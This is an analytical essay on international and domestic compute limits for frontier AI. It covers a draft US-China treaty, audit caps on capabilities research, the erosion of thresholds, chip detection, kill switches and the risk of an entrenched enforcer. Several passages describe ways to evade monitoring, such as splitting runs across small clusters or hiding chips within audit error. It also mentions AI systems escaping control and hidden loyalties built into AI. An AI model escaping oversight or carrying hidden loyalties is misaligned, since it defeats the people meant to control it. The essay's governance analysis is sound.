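A developer who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP would have to report its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. For example, a French university that wanted to train a model on 100 H100s for a month, which comes to about 10²³ FLOP, would need permission from both the American and Chinese inspectors.

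Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but the technical body would have to approve any transfer of chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would find it impractical to break the ban.

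Any country could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But because that decision requires consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on the two countries' intelligence agencies, which would keep watching each other and receive everything the technical body learned.

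Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft lets no country keep what it denies to others, since the training ban would also bind the United States and China. It does allow smaller exemptions. The technical body could permit larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless a council member objected. Military data centres could get less intrusive inspections, and companies could keep running their existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and under the ban no newcomer could train another. The owners of those models might earn something like a licence rent, although developers have published many of the models, which would limit what the remaining owners could charge.

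The council could punish a violation by calling for sanctions or requiring a country to give up chips. A member country could also act without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that somebody was breaching the agreement by trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the country could bomb a data centre or sabotage it through a cyberattack. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

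Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is also presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a harmless model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore fall under the same article as one trying to build superintelligence. A response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was.

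### Auditors in American companies

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, has designed limits that the United States could impose alone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies might, for example, have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers.

Another option would let some development continue. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company would have little reason to use that compute to develop improvements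 its competitors could immediately copy. The government would measure how capable the leading models were and adjust the shares.

Alternatively, the government could restrict which models may be used for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one.

The last option would give officials and assessors the most discretion. Outside experts would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%. They consider this the ideal system if the government runs it well, but less robust than the others to a malicious or incompetent government. Estimates of existential risk depend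 heavily on who makes them, whereas an auditor can count hours of chip use.

In November Larsen and Dean worked out the audit in more detail. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Companies could begin voluntarily, letting competitors and the public check whether a company that promised to slow down was doing so. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research by a year.

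The proposal acknowledges that work on capabilities is hard to define, and it would have companies classify their own computing jobs, partly with the help of AI. The cap's strictness would depend largely on whether the company or the auditor had the final say on doubtful cases.

| | Scher and colleagues | Lifland and colleagues | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The United States and China, by consensus | The US government | Companies at first, possibly the government later |
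| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Auditors and outside evaluators | An independent auditor |
| Who is exempt | Existing models and approved uses | Foreign companies | Companies that do not take part, until the law requires it |
| Who punishes | The council or a member country | The US government | The public and competitors, or the government once there is a law |
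| How it ends | The council agrees to lift it | An international agreement replaces it | A more durable policy replaces it, ideally within a year |

The AI Futures Project's larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start with domestic regulation, partly because slower American companies would have less for Chinese companies to copy or steal. Larsen and Dean expect the extra year to be too short to prevent disaster by itself, and want governments to use it to put in place either Plan A or an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

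Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, concentrate on how to get China to agree. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. This would leave much of the power to punish in Washington, which can restrict trade without setting up an international body. Even with a trade threat, somebody would still have to inspect to find out whether China is secretly training a forbidden model. The United States might also need its allies to restrict trade too, which they refused to do in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

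### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive as training methods become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do after two years what had initially taken 6 × 6 × 10²⁴ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could then lawfully build models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

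To keep the same models out of reach, the enforcer would have to divide the threshold by six every year. It would also have to keep lowering the maximum size of cluster that people may own without monitoring, because small clusters would become able to do what once took large ones.

| Years since the start | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the start | Ban needed to keep the same models out of reach | Largest unmonitored cluster |
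|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 H100s |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.44 of an H100 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.07 of an H100 |

By the second year a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored, and by the third a good gaming computer would be too. Scher and colleagues use a slower rate of threefold a year, which would bring the limit below one H100 in the third year instead. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

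The table probably exaggerates how fast this would happen under a treaty. Researchers made their past gains while companies gave them more and more compute for experiments, and under a ban they would have much less. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Delay also matters, because they chose 10²⁴ FLOP with the training methods of August 2025 in mind. If those methods improve sixfold a year, the same amount of compute would achieve about eleven times as much by December 2026.

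Somebody therefore has to keep updating the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests a regular panel of experts, with regulators who can act quickly on its advice. It cites the European Commission, which can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model matched the previous leaders on a broad set of tests while using less compute. But it might struggle to keep pace, since most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

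The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would also weaken because companies keep buying chips. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a company's compute grew that fast, 15% of next year's total would equal 60% of this year's, close to the 64% that Larsen and Dean's example company now uses for capabilities research. The cap would still slow the company considerably, because without it the company could do about four times as much of this research.

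### From counting chips to supervising research

An enforcer could lower the threshold less often if it stopped the research that makes the threshold less effective. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training methods, faster or more efficient AI chips, and training a model across scattered sites. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing any research it prohibited outright. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it did not advance AI in general.

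Each country would punish its own researchers. American and Chinese officials would help to verify this by interviewing people who had worked in restricted fields, tracking their employment, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, although about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule for information about nuclear weapons as a precedent.

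Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then also have to monitor how people used finished models. Deleting a dangerous model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

Developers might also split a large training run across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit again, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assigning the search to intelligence agencies. Most of these measures would extend the enforcer's reach to people who had never trained a large model.

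### Where inspectors stop finding chips

*How to Catch a GPU* introduces the enforcement breaking point, the threshold at which a policy stops working because violations need too little compute. To enforce a limit, governments must prevent the misuse of monitored chips, keep track of new ones and find any that are hidden. As the threshold gets smaller, the search for hidden sites would fail first. The other two jobs become more expensive but remain possible, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and few factories make the chips.

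Satellites can recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

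Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 could do it in a month. So satellites alone could not enforce the draft treaty's ban, even if training methods did not improve. Scher and colleagues would also use sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers, whom member countries would offer asylum. They still expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, although their limit is 16 chips.

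Sales records have gaps as well. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. These estimates rest on public research, and the 10,000 figure comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

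To make the inspectors' search easier, Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but universities and small firms would come to depend on those companies for compute.

### Leaving an agreement and holding each other's keys

The draft treaty has no end date. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice under the same "extraordinary events" condition that North Korea used to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike North Korea, it would have to give up or disable the restricted technology, in this case its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The right to leave would therefore be of little use to a country that wanted to go on developing AI.

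Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of eight comparable international agreements or sets of agreements set out conditions for ending it entirely. Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a large data centre has been built. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

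A deadlock would have opposite effects under the two designs. In the draft treaty, the limits would continue unless the council's members agreed to lift them, so either the United States or China could keep them in force for everyone. Under Finke's plan, the limits would lapse unless the parties agreed to extend them. Developers who expected a lapse might spend the fifth year preparing to race.

It is also hard to choose conditions that nobody can manipulate. Finke warns that if governments agreed to relax the limit after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition without making AI safer.

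Finke assumes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but also describes proposals in which each signatory could halt the others' chips. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. Or manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip, so that the chip would work only while several governments kept renewing its licence. *How to Catch a GPU* lists kill switches in four of the eight proposals it compares.

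Mutual kill switches would change the balance of power within the council. The draft already allows for technology that would let the council switch off chips when inspectors cannot verify how their owners use them. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could jointly switch off a third country's chips, but each could block a shutdown of its own. Mutual kill switches would remove that veto. A government that had secretly prepared to break the agreement could also shut off its rival's clusters first and keep running its own hidden chips.

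Renewable licences would be easier to reverse, because a chip that had stopped could start again. But they would let each participating government interrupt the others' use of AI, including in hospitals and banks. If ten governments all had to renew a licence and each had a 5% chance of refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one refused would be about 40%. If approval from any seven were enough, the chance of a shutdown would fall to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the governments would decide independently, but allies might well refuse together.

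Nobody has yet built chip locks that could withstand a government trying to cheat covertly. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that developing them would take two to five years, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

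## Whether enforcing compute limits would entrench the enforcer

A government that could inspect every large data centre, or switch off other people's chips, would control a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. Critics of long-lasting limits fear that the enforcer would become entrenched, so secure that nobody could later take the power back. Defenders reply that ordinary governments have held back technologies without becoming dictatorships, or that an unrestrained AI race would concentrate power even more.

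### Whether a lasting pause needs a world government

Critics who expect tyranny argue that any country that broke a global pause could become enormously rich, so many would be tempted to break it. They also expect training an advanced model to keep getting cheaper until almost anybody can do it. Enforcing the pause would then require watching almost everybody, which only something like a world government could do, and a government with that much power would probably keep it.

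The temptation to break compute limits has been compared to the one that creates tax havens. Most governments would gain from a high minimum tax on capital, but some undercut the others to bring in money, and decades of diplomacy have not stopped them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tax haven needs only a law, while a country that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Large countries also tolerate tax havens because they don't fear them.

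Limits would still have to reach beyond the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Holding back the few other countries that could catch up is a much smaller job than governing the world. But nobody could force the United States or China to comply, so the arrangement would last only as long as both wanted it.

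The claim about falling costs is stronger, but it depends on how much research continues. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, roughly as it has in the past, and training methods become three times as efficient every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The table compares this case with one in which a ban slows efficiency gains to 20% a year.

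| What continues during a ban | Cost of the same model after ten years |
|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and threefold yearly gains in efficiency | about $100 |
| Cheaper chips and 20% yearly gains in efficiency | about $1 million |
| 20% yearly gains in efficiency, but no cheaper chips | about $16 million |

The table shows why a pause lasting decades would probably have to restrict research or monitor home computers, while one lasting a few years might avoid both. However, nobody knows whether methods could improve threefold every year for a decade, and investors and researchers would probably leave a restricted field.

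In a forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that Plan A would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster big enough to use them. That assumption looks less safe now that Anthropic has revealed how little compute most of its 2026 models used. Another commenter replied that the company's largest models may have used more.

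Whether falling costs would require mass surveillance depends on what inspectors need to see. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which everybody wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the feed whenever software flags something suspicious. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, whose author advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that controlling AI chips is more intrusive than controlling uranium. A government can ensure that uranium goes only to power plants without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so controlling how people use them intrudes on the users. The author spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's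 privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

Inspectors need less information to enforce a limit on training, however. They need to know whether a large cluster is training a new model or running a finished one, but they don't need to know what customers ask the finished one. The essay's objection becomes much stronger once small clusters can train dangerous models, or once somebody has trained one and inspectors have to control how people use it. The author accepts milder measures, such as some export controls and rules that make chip sellers check who their customers are.

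The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a powerful enforcer to a permanent tyranny. The power to inspect data centres doesn't give a government control of the police, the courts or the counting of votes. Enforcers have also given up powers they no longer needed, as the United States did with its veto in CoCom. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* answers that democracy is already in retreat in many places. Control over chips would be most dangerous under a leader who had already weakened the courts and the press, and supporters of a limit cannot choose who will be in office when it takes effect.

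### Technologies that ordinary institutions have held back

People who think a long pause could be undramatic point to technologies that ordinary laws and professional norms have stalled for decades. No nuclear reactor ordered in the United States after 1978 started operating until 2023. The country regulated the nuclear industry heavily and grew richer through others, though someone who had learned in 1978 that reactors would stall might have predicted a nuclear war or a police state. By this argument, people who work on AI also overestimate how much would have to go wrong for AI to stall.

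Regulation was one reason for the lack of new reactors, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. More importantly, the United States didn't need other countries to stop building them. France built dozens of reactors in the 1980s and China built dozens later, with little harm to the United States. An American government that feared superintelligence would have to worry about a Chinese company building it.

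Other cases also lacked a determined rival. Scientists and activists held back research on geoengineering, but no major power had made it a priority. An American start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His government had no wish to defend him, and a court sent him to prison the following year. Countries are more tempted to cut corners when they expect a large and immediate benefit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before the large trials had finished.

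The ban on biological weapons is the closest historical test of whether such limits can restrain a rival. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet government secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The ban therefore failed to restrain the country that mattered most, but it didn't create a powerful enforcer either. The United States could tolerate a ban that wasn't enforced because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Governments that thought a secret AI project might disempower everyone, including the country running it, would have less confidence in deterrence.

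These cases show that a long ban need not produce a dictatorship, which is a problem for the view that any long pause would probably lead to tyranny. They are weaker evidence that mild enforcement could hold back a technology that a major power badly wants, and most cover about fifty years or less. Defenders of ordinary institutions argue that a much longer restriction would depend on persuading each new generation to keep it, and that a police state has no obvious advantage in persuading them.

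A restriction on technology can become permanent without keeping the government that imposed it in power, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended seven of the country's oldest reactors for three months. They never restarted, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. By then, voters had replaced the government that ordered the suspension.

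### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including centralising chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they think the current path is much worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If the system did what its owners wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" could control the most powerful technology in existence. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system before anyone had one.

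This reply assumes that a superintelligence would obey the few individuals trying to rule through it. Scher and colleagues mostly reject that assumption, since they think developers are not on track to achieve such control. If they are right, the main danger of the race is that no human stays in control. Their point about power therefore matters most to people who are more optimistic than they are about controlling AI.

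Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and government then adopt. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

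A compute limit could make exclusive access to stronger models less likely if it stops everyone from training them. But if a government stops private companies while its own laboratory continues, or licenses only one company to continue, it creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. They recommend that several parties have access to the same capabilities and check one another, which is easier to arrange when more than one organisation can build a leading model.

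The comparison between a race and a limit can be put more exactly. Let *r* be the chance that somebody uses AI to take power permanently in an unrestrained race, and *e* the chance that the enforcer of a limit does so. Let *f* be the chance that the limit ends without any better protection against such a takeover, so that the race resumes with the same danger. A limit then reduces the total chance of a permanent takeover if

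e + (1 − e) × f × r < r

Suppose *r* is 20% and *f* is 50%. The total with a limit is then 14.5% if *e* is 5%, which is better than the race, and 23.5% if *e* is 15%, which is worse. The limit and the race have equal totals when *e* is about 11%. If the limit is much more likely to end with nothing gained, so that *f* is 90%, the break-even value of *e* falls to about 2.4%.

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out extinction, the main reason Scher and colleagues want a halt. It still helps locate the disagreement. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* in effect puts *e* high, and Scher and colleagues put *r* higher. The value of *f* gets less attention, although a limit that only delays the race carries the danger of an enforcer and provides little protection in return. It therefore matters what governments would do with the time.

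Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency to reduce the danger from the enforcer. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, so parts of the plan would use existing powers. This is less reassuring than they intend, because an enforcer that could combine those powers with control over chips would be stronger than one without existing powers.

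### Whether limits would protect the leading companies

Compute limits could also benefit the companies still allowed to develop powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many organisations can have powerful AI. They warn that with fewer developers, many products would depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect all the products built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff would have the access that serious safety research requires. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep others out.

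The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that central direction works well for improving known technologies and badly for discovering new ones. Soviet planners could put a man into space but fell behind in computers. American antitrust authorities, by contrast, forced open the markets of IBM and AT&T, which let start-ups build the software industry. Frey warns that established companies lobby for licensing rules that keep newcomers out, and that Chinese officials increasingly give licences, credit and contracts to firms they consider politically reliable.

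The prediction that concentration leads to stagnation does not fit AI very well so far. Frey reported that Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised GPUs for training language models, yet a year later Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. Slower progress would also not be an objection to a policy meant to slow progress. Frey's observation about China matters more, because an official who hands out compute permits could reward loyalty in the same way.

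The dispute has become less theoretical since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that essay in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Competitors who agree to hold back a product normally risk breaking antitrust law, for good reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an exemption from that law "a ruse".

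Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that he proposes in a second essay, including required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. A law would at least leave the final decision to people whom voters can remove, but it could still favour the leading companies if they helped to write it.

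Even a rule that treats everyone alike can help the largest companies. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on capabilities research. If it limited every developer to 15% of its compute, a large company with a million chips that had been spending 64% of them on such research would fall from 640,000 research chips to 150,000. A start-up with no customers that had been using all of its 100,000 chips for research would fall to 15,000. The large company would then have 10 times as many research chips as the start-up, up from 6.4 times. Larsen and Dean also consider applying the cap only to leading companies, which would avoid this problem but let the others catch up.

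Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against criminals and terrorists, whether or not they used AI, and would give no one control over compute. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that defending against superintelligence would require concentrated power and central control. They consider that danger less pressing than people misusing AI, and their case against limits depends heavily on that judgement.

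Kapoor and Narayanan also describe three features of extraordinary interventions: they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. A compute limit has the first feature. It has the second if the worry is misuse by customers, but not if the worry is that the developer's own system will escape control. The third depends on whether a legislature passes the limit or a president orders it. A limit that a legislature passed to prevent loss of control would therefore be less extraordinary than their general argument suggests.

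### How closely earlier regimes resemble a compute limit

Earlier enforcers differed in whether they kept the technology themselves, who could check them, and whether outsiders could supply what they had forbidden.

| Regime | Did the enforcer keep the technology? | Who could check the enforcer? | Could outsiders supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa gun licensing | Yes, and so did the lords | Lords with their own soldiers | Rarely until the 1850s, easily afterwards |
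| Ming ban on sea trade | Yes, until the 1430s | Officials, who could obstruct the emperor | Yes |
| CoCom | Yes, as did every member | Allies, who could refuse to cooperate | Sometimes, and spies took more |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states did | Other members, who had no means of forcing them | Rarely |
| US chip export controls | Yes | Congress and allies, to a limited extent | Increasingly |
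| Draft AI treaty | Chips and existing models, but no new large models | The United States and China would check each other | Hardly at all at present |

As written, the draft treaty compares well with past regimes because its enforcers would also give up what they forbid. However, Scher and colleagues admit that a country that kept its chips could quickly build superintelligence if it abandoned the agreement. The United States and China would therefore stay much closer to building it than any other country, like countries that enrich uranium but have not built a bomb. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to start again, but Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

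Mutual checking between the United States and China would also do little to protect citizens from their own governments. Each government would have a strong interest in discovering whether the other was secretly training a forbidden model, but little reason to care if the other used inspections to harass journalists or an opposition party's donors at home. Similarly, the allies in CoCom restrained one another's trade decisions but did nothing for an exporter whose own government had treated it unfairly.

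Checks inside a country would have to prevent the enforcer from entrenching itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, where they would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Using several organisations makes it harder for one captured or careless evaluator to hide a problem, although the company could presumably stop inviting them. The evaluators would also be monitoring the company, not the government that sets the compute limit.

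It also matters what an enforcer would have to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response but sees drawbacks in relying on this measure. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the second stage, in which models learn to do things like write code, so a company could improve a model substantially without changing its loss. Outsiders also can't see the loss unless the company shares it, whereas they can photograph a data centre.

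Outside supply weakens both a restriction and its enforcer. Rifles from foreign merchants helped Chōshū defeat the shogunate. Anyone resisting an authority that controlled chips would currently have few places to buy them, which makes this enforcer potentially stronger than most earlier ones. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, think rivals can match the leading models within months because the techniques are widely known. That would make a lasting monopoly unlikely, but it would also tempt the enforcer to add restrictions each time someone got around the existing ones, so a limit that was easy to evade at first could become oppressive.

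The biggest difference from the past may be the cost of watching people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees, one for every 180 citizens, and perhaps 180,000 informants, yet it could monitor only a fraction of what people said. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 21,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 7.7 million a year. If an AI model can process a million tokens for 10 cents, analysing that speech would cost 77 cents a year per person, or about $12 million for East Germany's 16 million people. Microphones, storage and arrests would add a great deal to the cost, but the ruler would no longer need large numbers of people to listen.

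Surveillance by software would also remove an unplanned protection. Japanese villagers decided which of their neighbours could have a gun, Ming officers took bribes from smugglers, and enforcement everywhere depended on people who might be lazy, corrupt or unwilling. Software would make fewer exceptions. A ban on training larger models would not prevent such surveillance, because existing models are good enough for much of it and the draft treaty lets people keep running them. An enforcer of compute limits would need to watch ordinary people only if small computers became dangerous, but by then the tools for watching them would be cheap. Governments without a compute limit would have the same tools, so only part of this danger comes from the limit.

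### What safeguards would cost

Forbidding the enforcer from building the AI it denies to others would do the most to prevent exclusive access. The rule would have to cover military and intelligence agencies, which are the hardest to inspect and the most likely to get an exception. It would also prevent the enforcer from developing stronger AI for defence, or from studying dangerous systems before a violator built one. If a secret project succeeded, the countries that had obeyed would have nothing comparable to respond with. A government that takes this possibility seriously will want a small laboratory of its own, which would make the safeguard much weaker.

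The law could also limit inspectors to auditing records of chip use, as Larsen and Dean propose. They admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. More intrusive auditing would reduce the error but reveal more about the company and its customers. Even the basic records in Larsen and Dean's example identify the user, the model and the data for each job.

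Courts can help, but usually slowly. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, and the government relaxed its rules the next year. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as a case of courts and the executive together rolling back a restriction that had gone too far.

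Five years would be a long time for a company to wait to recover chips that were wrongly taken. But if a judge suspended every order until a trial, a developer could finish a forbidden training run before the trial began. A compromise would let inspectors stop a run at once and require a judge to review the order within, say, two weeks. An honest developer would lose at most two weeks, and the limit would be only slightly weaker. The harder problem is that judges often defer to governments on national security, and no domestic court could overrule a council of foreign powers.

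An expiry date forces the enforcer to ask for its power again. Within a year, scientists replaced their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments with safety guidelines. But legislatures often renew such powers out of habit or fear. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the FBI wider access to business records until the end of 2005, then extended the power several times before it lapsed in 2020. Renewal would be especially likely for AI if the law required proof that new systems were safe, since nobody knows how to provide it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their halt, such as a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether anyone had met them.

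Setting a firm end date would weaken the limit most, because everyone could prepare for it. If computing became four times cheaper during a five-year limit, a developer with the same budget could start a training run four times as large on the day it ended, even without better methods. Raising the limit in steps would make the jump smaller, but somebody would have to manage the steps, so part of the enforcer would remain in place.

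Dividing authority among several parties makes abuse harder if their interests differ. Ten allied governments with the same enemy may provide less protection than three that distrust one another. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have the power to change their proposed treaty, because a small council can respond faster. More vetoes would make it harder to extend surveillance without good reason, but also harder to lower the compute threshold when training methods improved.

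The rules could treat these decisions differently. For example, any one key-holder could stop a suspicious training run for a week, while all of them would have to agree before inspectors got new powers over people or smaller computers. That would protect citizens fairly well against a gradual expansion of the regime. But a single government could also block an expansion that was needed, and the limit would then fail as soon as small, unmonitored clusters could train the models it was meant to stop.
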